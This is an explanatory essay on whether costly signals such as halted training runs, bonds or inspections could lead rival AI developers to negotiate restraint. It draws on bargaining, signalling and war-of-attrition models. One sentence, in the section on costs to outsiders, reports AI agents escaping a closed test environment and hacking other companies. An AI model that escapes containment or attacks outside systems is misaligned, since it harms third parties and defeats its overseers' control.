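# Can costly signals bring AI developers to negotiate restraint?

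## Why do rivals keep racing when both would gain from slowing down?

In economics and political science, a costly signal is an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would not do it, or would have to give up more to do it. A maker of shoddy goods, for example, cannot afford to copy a competitor's long warranty. This matters for advanced AI because leaders of the companies that build it say they are in a race, and some of them say they would accept restraint if their rivals did too. Restraint means choosing not to advance, or not to exploit, a capability one could have. It can take the form of a pause, which stops development, or a slowdown, which reduces its speed. A developer might try to get its rivals to negotiate by first making a visible sacrifice, such as halting a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) or admitting inspectors.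 Whether this could work depends on what keeps the rivals racing.

Two of those leaders spoke about a slowdown at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which takes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. In a separate session, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he wished there were five to ten years left before AI matched human abilities, though he expected one or two. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement"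 with them, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of AI competition, begins from these remarks. Like its source, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, it credits Amodei with saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world". The Forum's transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes that line to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little, since both men stated the preference in other words during the same session.

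### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) analyzed this problem for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starting from the fact that wars are costly and yet recur. Whatever outcome a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree to it at the start and keep what they spent on fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a settlement they both preferred, not just that each expected to gain. The same is true of an AI race. The size of the prize explains why two developers want it, but not why they spend resources competing for it when they could divide it.

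Fearon's model has two sides, A and B, and a prize that they can divide in any proportion. Let *x* be A's share, between 0 and 1, so that B gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A the amount *c*_A and B the amount *c*_B. Both costs are fractions of the prize, so a fight over something of little value counts as expensive even when it does little damage. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average result, A expects *p* − *c*_A from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*_B. A prefers any share larger than *p* − *c*_A. B prefers a deal whenever 1 − *x* is larger than 1 − *p* − *c*_B, which rearranges to *x* < *p* + *c*_B. Both therefore prefer a deal to a fight whenever

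*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_B.

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to continued conflict. Its width is *c*_A + *c*_B, the two sides' combined costs of fighting, so it exists whenever fighting is costly to either side.

Fearon illustrates this with two parties dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. A race to build advanced AI could also end in a disaster that destroys the prize. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each spends 20 and has an even chance of winning, but their haste creates a 10% chance of such a disaster. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 25 to each, and any split of the full prize that gives A between 25 and 75 is better for both. In Fearon's notation, *p*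 is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.25 of the prize, made up of 0.20 in spending and 0.05 in expected loss from the disaster.

The example optimistically assumes that slowing down preserves the whole prize at no cost. A real slowdown would delay revenue and require someone to pay for monitoring, and a third developer outside the deal might take part of the market. If restraint preserved only 80 of the 100, A's share would have to be between 25 and 55, because B would still insist on 25. If it preserved only 50, nothing would be left to bargain over.

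Fearon's argument depends on three further assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently; the prize is divisible; and neither side is risk-seeking. He considers the last assumption safe for heads of state, who normally want to keep their territory and power. It may be less safe for a start-up, whose shareholders can lose no more than they invested and whose founders may prefer a chance at everything to a secure share.

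Raising the costs of the race widens the range of possible deals but is not enough to produce one. Suppose the two developers have agreed to hold back and split the prize evenly. If one then races in secret while the other keeps its word, the secret racer is sure to win unless the disaster strikes.

| | Original race | Spending rises to 35 each | Disaster risk rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back: each gets | 50 | 50 | 50 |
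| Both race: each gets | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| One races alone: the racer gets | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| One races alone: the other gets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares for A that beat racing | 25 to 75 | 10 to 90 | 10 to 90 |

In the original race, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 70 points instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 25 instead of zero if the other races. Both therefore race. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. When spending rises to 35, racing becomes much less attractive and the range grows from 50 points to 80, but the dilemma remains because racing alone still yields 55 points, compared with 50 when both hold back.

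A disaster risk of 40% produces exactly the same range but different incentives. A developer that races alone now gets 40, less than the 50 it would get by keeping the deal, so each developer wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops. This is an assurance problem with two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and a developer that expects its rival to race will still race. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar change in incentives in a model where technology advances over time. Each developer in the example would stop regardless of the other only if the disaster risk were above 60%, where mutual racing is worth less than nothing, and only if it believed that figure.

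In every column of the table, both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so an executive could sincerely advocate a pause that everyone joined and still run a company that would cheat on it. Hassabis's answer and Amodei's wish at Davos are therefore compatible with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance problem. The speakers gave up very little by making these remarks, and rivals still have to guess what either company would do once the other had stopped.

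### What stands in the way of a deal

If a range of better deals nearly always exists, something must keep the parties from reaching one. Fearon accepts two main explanations and a third that he finds less convincing.

Fearon's first explanation is private information together with a reason to misrepresent it. A party's type is what it knows about its own aims or costs that its rivals do not. Private knowledge about strength can eliminate the range of splits that both sides would accept. If each developer in the original example believes that it has an 80% chance of winning, each values the race at 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 52. Together they demand 104 from a prize of 100, so no split satisfies both. At least one of them must be wrong, but they cannot settle which by talking. A developer can demand a larger share if it convinces its rival that its unreleased model is far ahead, so the rival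 has reason to doubt the claim even when it is true. Fearon argues that ignorance alone explains little, because the parties could in principle tell each other what they know if they had no such reason to doubt each other.

AI developers hide their intentions from one another as well as their strength. Satellite images can show how big a data center is, but not what software it runs, let alone whether its owner would honor a pause. A reliable developer keeps a deal if its rival does, while an opportunist breaks it when it would gain by doing so. Because an opportunist benefits from appearing reliable, both will claim good faith in much the same words.

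Fearon deliberately leaves out cases where two groups of analysts read the same evidence about a complicated world and reach different conclusions. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. This is a large omission for AI, because well-informed people who have read the same papers differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. A developer who thinks the risk is 1% may still think so after its rivals have shared all their files with it.

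The second explanation is the commitment problem. A deal fails because everyone knows that a party will later have reason to break it. In the first two columns of the table, both developers can know and agree on every number and still refuse to stop, because each can see that the other would gain by racing alone. Fearon argues that an explanation of war must identify the temptation that makes a particular bargain fail, and that the common argument that wars happen simply because no world government prevents them is not enough. In the second column, that temptation is the difference between 55 and 50. It can grow if racing makes one side so strong that it no longer fears the other's response.

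If some developers are reliable and others are not, a costly signal may help a rival tell them apart. But if every developer faces the payoffs in the first column and cares about nothing else, none of them is reliable, and only a change in the payoffs will help.

The third explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. In Fearon's example, two princes cannot each have the Spanish throne. The first company or state to build a sufficiently powerful system might likewise gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Such a lead may be impossible to divide. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains much, because parties can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two developers could toss a coin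 for the right to build first, and in the example the toss would be worth 50 to each of them, twice the value of racing. They could instead agree that the winner would share the proceeds. Both arrangements face a commitment problem, because the loser of the toss would have to accept the result, and a winner that had agreed to share would have to pay after becoming the stronger party.

### What the race costs

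The terms *c*_A and *c*_B include three kinds of cost, which differ in who bears them and in what a developer saves by stopping alone.

The first reason is money. In December 2026 OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025, and as late as February 2026 it forecast $25 billion for the year, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agreements to buy computing power would cost about $750 billion through 2030.

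Cash burn is a poor measure of what a deal would save. Some of the money goes to running models for paying customers, and a developer with no rivals would still buy computers. Burn is also net of revenue, so a company with high sales can spend heavily and burn little cash. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites *Financial Times* figures that put OpenAI's quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million. For that quarter, the third of 2026, 杨 reports revenue of about $10 billion at OpenAI and nearly $17 billion at Anthropic. Together, these figures imply operating expenses of roughly $23.5 billion at OpenAI and $17.5 billion at Anthropic. Anthropic was spending about three quarters as much as OpenAI, but its revenue covered nearly all of its expenses.

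Such differences shift the range. If B's cost of racing in the original example fell from 20 to 5, racing would be worth 40 to B, and the most A could obtain in a deal would drop from 75 to 60. The side under less strain can hold out for more, so the side under more strain has a reason to hide it. OpenAI still had over $100 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter, according to 杨. But Dagens PS's *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company had trouble completing a funding round already cut from $30 billion to $20 billion. A company that must keep raising capital has to look to investors as if it is winning, so pausing alone would probably hurt it more than the savings on computing suggest.

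A second loss from racing is the safety work that developers skip, which does not appear in any company's accounts. At Davos, Hassabis said that making AI safe is a very tractable technical problem given enough time, but that projects racing one another would make it much harder. A developer in a hurry may shorten its tests or release a model before it understands a fault. Rivals cannot easily observe these shortcuts, so each may suspect the others of taking more than they admit. A developer that slows down alone can restore its own testing, but it cannot make its competitors do the same.

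Finally, the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, including people outside the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits, and its likelihood depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced the technology. A trailing firm that stops saves money but does not reduce the danger. Even a leader that stops reduces the danger only until its rival overtakes it.

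The bargaining model also leaves out harm to outsiders. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the gains of war while citizens suffer the losses, although he considers such cases very important in practice. For an AI company, *c*_A includes only what the company itself stands to lose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The victims' losses count in OpenAI's *c*_A only to the extent that they hurt OpenAI's finances or reputation. Two developers may therefore agree to a deal that leaves the public badly exposed, and a slowdown that would benefit the public overall may fall outside the range they would accept.

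### Companies under one government, states under none

Amodei's doubts at Davos concerned states. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. Unlike rival states, two companies in one country answer to a government that can write a slowdown into law, inspect them both and punish the one that cheats. In the original example, a guaranteed penalty of more than 20 for racing would make restraint the better choice when the other side holds back.

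Hassabis later proposed something of this sort. Semafor reported that in July 2026 he called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers if major risks came to light. Employees of leading AI companies have also sought government help. Axios counted more than 1,200 of their signatures on a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

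The government that could enforce a pause at home also competes abroad. Axios reports that American policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. That fear gives officials a reason to leave their own companies unrestrained, even when those companies ask for a common rule. The two states also have no authority above them to police an agreement, such as a court that could stop a training run. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Washington and Beijing can still watch each other, threaten to resume racing and withhold later benefits.

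## When does paying a cost make a promise believable?

A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has to persuade them that it will keep its side of the deal, and a promise alone is rarely enough. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same outcome, such as two friends arranging by phone where to meet. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer, as Trager recounts in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024).

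Rival developers' interests conflict because a developer that has decided to race still wants its rival to stop. Even in the race with a 40% risk of disaster, it gets 40 if its rival stops and 10 if its rival races, so it will urge the rival to stop. Reliable developers and opportunists both make the same promise to hold back, so the promise gives a rival no reason to revise its guess about which one it faces. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI companies' declarations of ethical commitment. Such statements are evidence of good intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave well.

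### Spence's condition

Employers face a similar difficulty, since a weak applicant can claim to be hardworking as easily as a strong one. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when employers could use education to tell the two apart, even if it taught applicants nothing useful. In his example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to an employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

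Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers then have no reason to get any amount of education other than zero or *y*\*. After subtracting the cost of education, a Group I worker gets 2 − *y*\* with it and 1 without it, so they choose none if *y*\* is above 1. A Group II worker gets 2 − *y*\*/2 with it and 1 without it, so they choose *y*\* if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types reveal themselves by acting differently. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, which is called a pooling equilibrium.

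Spence concluded that a signal cannot distinguish applicants unless it costs the more productive ones less. In his example everyone gains the same amount, 1, by passing for a Group II worker, so the two groups need to differ only in their costs. Developers that promise restraint also differ in what they gain if a rival believes them. Let *G*_R and *G*_O be the gains to a reliable type and an opportunist from convincing the rival, and let *K*_R and *K*_O be what the signal costs each of them. The signal separates the two types if

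*K*_R < *G*_R and *K*_O > *G*_O.

A costly signal makes a promise believable only if sending it is worthwhile for a developer that would keep the promise but not for an opportunist. A signal that costs the opportunist somewhat more can still fail this test if the opportunist also gains much more from the rival's trust.

Signaling can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, if the two groups of workers are equally large and nobody buys education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When education separates the groups, Group I workers get 1 and Group II workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for it, so every worker is worse off. The information only changes who gets paid what. A believable promise of restraint could do more good, because it could end a race that harms both sides, but the signal still has to cost less than the deal is worth.

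An employer hires often enough to learn whether its beliefs about education are right. A leading AI developer may halt a major training run once or never, so its rivals may have to guess what a halt means without past cases to learn from. Spence deliberately chose a market whose applicants appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The few companies at the front of AI have an advantage over those applicants because they deal with one another for years, and a record of kept promises can make the next one somewhat more believable.

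### Burned money, a bond and a halt

Suppose a developer proposes a slowdown, and its rival will agree only if it expects the developer to comply. Otherwise the race continues. The payoffs below are gains or losses relative to continuing the race, which has a payoff of 0.

| | Reliable type | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep to the slowdown | 30 | 10 |
| The developer breaks the slowdown | 20 | 50 |
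| Best result after burning 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Best result after posting a bond of 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Best result after a halt that costs 5 or 55 | 25 | −5 |

The last three rows assume that the rival then agrees to slow down. The reliable type would keep the deal, because it gets 30 from keeping it and 20 from breaking it. The opportunist would break the deal, because it gets 50 from breaking it and 10 from keeping it. The rival's agreement is therefore worth 30 to the reliable type and 50 to the opportunist.

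The developer might first try to prove its sincerity by burning money, which means spending a sum that it can't recover and that buys it nothing else. The reliable type would burn at most 30, while the opportunist would burn up to 50. No sum separates them, because the opportunist would match anything the reliable type would burn. Only an opportunist could still come out ahead after burning more than 30, so a sacrifice that large should make the rival more suspicious.

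A bond, by contrast, is money that the developer deposits with a third party, gets back if it keeps the deal and forfeits if it breaks the deal. With a bond of 45, the opportunist would gain only 50 − 45 = 5 by breaking the deal, so it prefers to comply and take 10. Any bond above 40 gives it reason to comply. Both types are willing to post such a bond, so the rival still does not know which one it faces, but it does not need to know, because either type would keep the deal. A bond of 20 would be too small, because the opportunist could break the deal, forfeit the money and still gain 30, which is more than the 10 it would get by complying.

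Now suppose the developer can halt a training run before the rival has agreed to anything, and that halting costs a reliable type 5 and an opportunist 55. A reliable type would get 30 − 5 = 25, so it would halt. An opportunist would get 50 − 55 = −5, so it would rather keep racing. The rival can therefore treat a halt as proof that the developer is reliable.

The halt could cost the two types such different amounts if they had different plans for the model. Each loses 5 in delayed revenue and idle staff. The opportunist also gives up a lead, which it valued at 50, that it meant to use against its rivals, while the reliable type had no such plan. If both had only meant to sell the model to the same customers, the halt would cost them the same and would work no better than burning money.

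A large cost thus proves little unless it is higher for a party that intends to defect. The halt is convincing and burning 25 is not, even though the halt costs the reliable type only a fifth as much. Commentators therefore can't judge a company's pause by the revenue it lost. They would need to estimate what an opportunist in the same position would have lost.

Burned money can be useful when combined with a bond. Suppose that posting the bond of 45 also costs the developer 15 in fees and lost interest, which it never gets back. With the bond at stake, the opportunist can gain at most 10 from the deal, so it won't pay 15 to enter. The reliable type still comes out 15 ahead. A fee of 15 would be useless without the bond, which removes most of what the opportunist hoped to gain from the rival's trust.

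### Four kinds of cost

Scholars of international relations first worked out these differences for threats of war. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared this method with sinking costs. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops, and ties hands by arranging to suffer later for not following through. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a public threat and backing down.

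In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply to every real case. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with clarifying the difference between commitment and signaling, which earlier scholars had often confused. The bond is a commitment because it changes what the developer will later want to do, while the burned money is a signal that can at most reveal what the developer already wanted.

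In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek points out that Fearon's two categories differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. Each of these can vary separately, which allows four kinds of cost, so Quek adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied the four categories to AI.

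A sunk cost is one that the sender pays upfront and never recovers, whatever it does later. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. A developer that builds such a facility has spent the money whether or not it later releases a dangerous model.

Tying hands means arranging to face a penalty later only if one breaks one's word. A company can do this by publicly committing to test its models before release. If it breaks the commitment, it may lose customers, employees or the goodwill of regulators. The penalty can also come from markets. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, finds that a leader's statement of intent alone can be fully informative if competing firms make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. If a developer announced a slowdown and its chip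 suppliers promptly sold its reserved capacity to someone else, the loss would hurt the developer far more if it secretly meant to keep racing than if it meant to slow down.

Installment costs fall due in the future, whether or not the sender keeps its promise. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States maintains abroad to show that it will defend an ally. A base in a NATO country costs an estimated $260 million a year. CSET's AI examples include continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centers. But the sender may stop paying. A developer that promises to fund inspectors for five years can send them home after one, so rivals also have to judge whether it will keep funding them. Quek observes that the sender may need to tie its hands to make the promise of future payments credible. Some installments are harder to escape, for instance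 when dismantling an installation would cost more than maintaining it.

A reducible cost is one that the sender pays up front and recovers by keeping its word, like a deposit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could still use the chips remotely, but the host might seize or destroy them if the United States broke a promise not to use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. CSET gives the example of investing in AI models that are easier to interpret. This is a weaker signal of restraint because such models may also be easier to fix and sell, so the investment could pay off just as well for a developer that doesn't intend to show restraint.

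Real acts seldom fit one category. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and Quek thinks that most supposed examples of sunk costs in international relations are mixtures. When a developer publicly halts a training run, it wastes staff time, loses revenue for as long as the halt lasts, and stakes its reputation on not restarting. But if it has saved a copy of the half-trained model, it can recover part of its loss by breaking its word and restarting. This possibility, which Quek mentions in passing for threats, is the reverse of a deposit and makes the sender less credible.

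### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon and Quek mainly discuss signals of resolve, by which a state shows that it will fight. A developer proposing a slowdown has to send a signal of reassurance, showing that it will not exploit its rival. When two states dispute a territory, the one that values it more is more likely to fight for it and also gains more if the other backs down. It will therefore pay more to make its threat credible, so a large sunk cost is good evidence that the threat is sincere. With a promise of restraint, the party that will pay most may be the one that should not be trusted. The opportunist in the example gained 50 from its rival's trust, while the reliable type gained 30. Patell and Guest find the same problem for a state on course to a decisive strategic advantage, since an aggressive state has more to gain from being left in peace and will copy any sunk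 cost. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centers can easily convince its rivals that it intends to race, but spending a similar sum on something else is not enough to show that it intends to stop.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, identified a way around this problem. Reassurance is possible if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A party that cooperates first risks being exploited, which would hurt either type equally. But an untrustworthy party that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit a cooperative rival, a chance the trustworthy party does not want. The untrustworthy party therefore loses more by cooperating, as Spence's condition requires.

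Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. In each of two rounds, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the second round, which represents the main deal, both get 0 if both defect, and a player that cooperates alone loses 1. A reliable player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, which means defecting while the other cooperates. An opportunist gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *α*, so *α* = 0.5 puts half as much at stake as the main deal. Each player starts with a level of trust *t*, the probability it assigns to the other being reliable.

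If the players went straight to the main deal, a reliable player would cooperate only if *t* were above one half. Suppose it is only 0.2. A smaller first step can help if reliable players take it, opportunists do not, and players trust anyone who has taken it. Under those expectations, the two types can expect the following totals over both rounds:

| Stakes of the first step (*α*) | Reliable: takes the step | Reliable: refuses | Opportunist: takes the step | Opportunist: refuses |
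|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

A step with stakes of 0.3 is too small to distinguish a reliable player from an opportunist, because the opportunist does better by taking it, winning the other player's trust and then exploiting that trust in the main deal. At 0.8, even a reliable player refuses, because it has too much to lose if the other player turns out to be an opportunist. At 0.5, the reliable player takes the step and the opportunist refuses, so taking it is a credible signal of reliability.

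The general result follows from comparing each type's two options. An opportunist expects 2*αt* if it refuses the first step and *t*(*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α* if it takes it, so it refuses when *α* is above 2*t*. A reliable player expects *αt* if it refuses and *t*(2*α* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*α* if it takes the step. When trust is below one half, it takes the step as long as *α* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The first step therefore separates the types whenever

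2*t* < *α* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The upper limit is always higher than the lower one, so as long as *t* is above zero, a suitable first step exists however little the players trust each other. Kydd concluded, optimistically, that reliable parties can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. It runs from 0.40 to 0.67 when *t* is 0.2, and only from 0.20 to 0.25 when *t* is 0.1. A developer would probably offer too little or too much unless it knew fairly precisely how suspicious its rival was.

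Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of one another, doubt that leaders will find the right step in practice. They argue that cooperative gestures are nearly always either so easy to make that hostile states copy them or so risky that friendly states avoid them. Kydd shows mathematically that a step between these extremes exists for rational players, but not that real leaders would recognize one. Yoder and Haynes distinguish a signal's objective credibility, meaning that reliable types are more likely to send it, from its subjective credibility, meaning how far it changes recipients' minds. In their laboratory test of the model, people cooperated less often than it predicts.

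The model also assumes that the players can make the first step as small as they like and that a betrayed player survives to the second round. Two AI developers might start by withholding one product or halting one training run for a few weeks. But if a few weeks could decide the race, no halt would be small enough to be a safe first step.

### What rivals need to see

In the example of the halt, the rival knew that the developer had really stopped and what stopping would have cost each type. In reality the training run takes place inside a company's own data centers. One of the questions Rosenstock raises about any signal is how easily someone could send it without doing what it represents. An opportunist that announced a halt and went on training in secret might lose only the 5 that the reliable type loses, and not 55. If the rival exposed the deception with probability *d* and then resumed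 the race, the opportunist could expect

(1 − *d*) × 50 − 5,

which is more than 0 unless *d* is above 0.9. The rival would have to catch more than nine fakes in ten to make them unprofitable. If a developer caught faking also had to pay a penalty of 50, catching 45% of them would be enough.

A rival that can verify the halt still needs to know what the developer would have done otherwise. A developer gives up almost nothing by halting a run that was already failing or one for which it had too few chips. Patell and Guest make a related point about research on getting AI models to follow written specifications. Developers and governments want this work for their own reasons, so its value as a signal depends on how much of it they would have done anyway.

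Different audiences can also draw different conclusions from the same act. Investors may take a halt as a sign that the company is short of money, while a foreign government may suspect that the company stopped because it had built something frighteningly powerful. Patell and Guest see this danger in some of their own proposals. If Washington tightened oversight of secret weapons programs that use AI, it might reassure adversaries about how it would use the weapons, but might also convince them that the weapons were nearly finished. CSET warns that officials may misread a signal if they lack the background to assess the technology, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

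Developers can reduce such misunderstandings by disclosing more, but CSET notes that the transparency that makes a signal work can conflict with privacy and security. A developer that opens its records to prove that it has halted its best model also shows its rivals how good that model was. The rivals may learn from the records how to catch up, or conclude that they are further behind than they thought and speed up their own development.

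## Does it help to show that the race costs you too much?

A developer that wants a slowdown could show its rivals its accounts to prove that it can't afford to keep racing. They would probably believe it, because few companies gain by looking weaker than they are. But they might respond by slowing down, speeding up or carrying on, depending on whether the race is an assurance problem, a war of attrition or a prisoner's dilemma.

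### When the last to quit takes the prize

In a war of attrition, each side pays to stay in and the last to quit takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh trace the continuous-time version to John Maynard Smith, who used it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth 100, and each loses 10 a month for as long as both stay in. Neither can plan to quit on a fixed date, because its rival would respond either by waiting for that date or by quitting at once. In the symmetric equilibrium each quits at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and staying. Over a short time *dt*, staying costs A 10 *dt*. If B quits at rate *h*, staying also gives A a probability *h dt* of winning 100. The two balance when

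10 *dt* = 100 *h dt*, so *h* = 0.1.

Each side therefore quits at a rate of 10% a month. On average, the contest lasts five months and the two developers spend 100 between them, the full value of the market. Each expects a net gain of zero, whereas an even split at the start would have given each 50.

Now suppose A reveals that it has only enough money for three months. B needs to spend at most 30 to win 100, so it will wait, and A quits at once. Larger reserves don't help A if B has no such limit. If A had money for 12 months, B would rather wait than quit once fewer than ten months remained, and A would then be certain to lose. A therefore has no reason to stay past month two. B needs to hold out for only two months from the start, so A again quits at once.

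The admission also removes any chance of a deal. While the sides were evenly matched, each expected to gain nothing by fighting on and would have accepted almost any share of the market. Once B expects A to quit immediately, fighting on is worth 100 to B, which is more than any split would give it.

High monthly costs have a less obvious effect than low reserves. If both sides know that A loses 20 a month, B has to quit at a rate of 20% a month to keep A indifferent between staying and quitting, while A still quits at 10%. Taken literally, this means that A's higher costs make B give up sooner. But the result is fragile. Suppose each side sees a 1% chance that the other will never quit. Because B quits at 20% a month, it would have to stay in for 23 months to convince A that it will never quit. A, which quits at 10%, would need 46 months. Both have to reach that point at the same time, which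 is possible only if A gives up at the very start with a probability of 90%.

In a war of attrition, a developer's admission that its costs are high is believable because it hurts the developer, whose rival now expects to win by waiting. The developer does better to appear able to afford a long race.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same admission does no harm, but it doesn't help either. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, uses a model to show when two countries face such a dilemma. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less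 priority to reducing risk.

The country that builds AGI first gets *F* and the other gets a smaller amount *S*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost *c* on both, representing the danger of misuse, war or loss of control over the system.

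A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) and costs it *c*, so acceleration pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*.

If the rival is already accelerating, accelerating too raises a country's chance of being first from *x* to 0.5. The gain is the same, but accelerating adds no cost because both countries will bear *c* anyway. Acceleration is therefore the best response to acceleration, however large *c* is. When the inequality holds, acceleration is also the best response to restraint, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

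Suppose *F* is 100, *S* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates: each gets | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate: each gets | 50 | 30 |
| One accelerates alone: it gets | 74 | 54 |
| One accelerates alone: the other gets | 26 | 6 |

With a shared cost of 10, each country gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by holding back if the other holds back. If the other accelerates, it gets 50 by accelerating and 26 by holding back, so it accelerates whatever the other does. Suppose country A proves that accelerating would cost it, but not its rival, a further 30. A would then hold back whatever its rival did, because accelerating would get it 44 instead of 60 if the rival held back and 20 instead of 26 if the rival accelerated. The rival would still accelerate, as it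 would have without the proof.

Several of RAND's assumptions help produce the dilemma. In its model, one country is certain to build AGI, so mutual restraint makes the race safer but does not end it. Moving faster improves a country's odds of coming first, which is worth more than coming second. The danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back alone does not reduce it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, or if the second mover could benefit from the first mover's work. They also assume that both countries already know and agree on every number in the model, so neither has anything to reveal.

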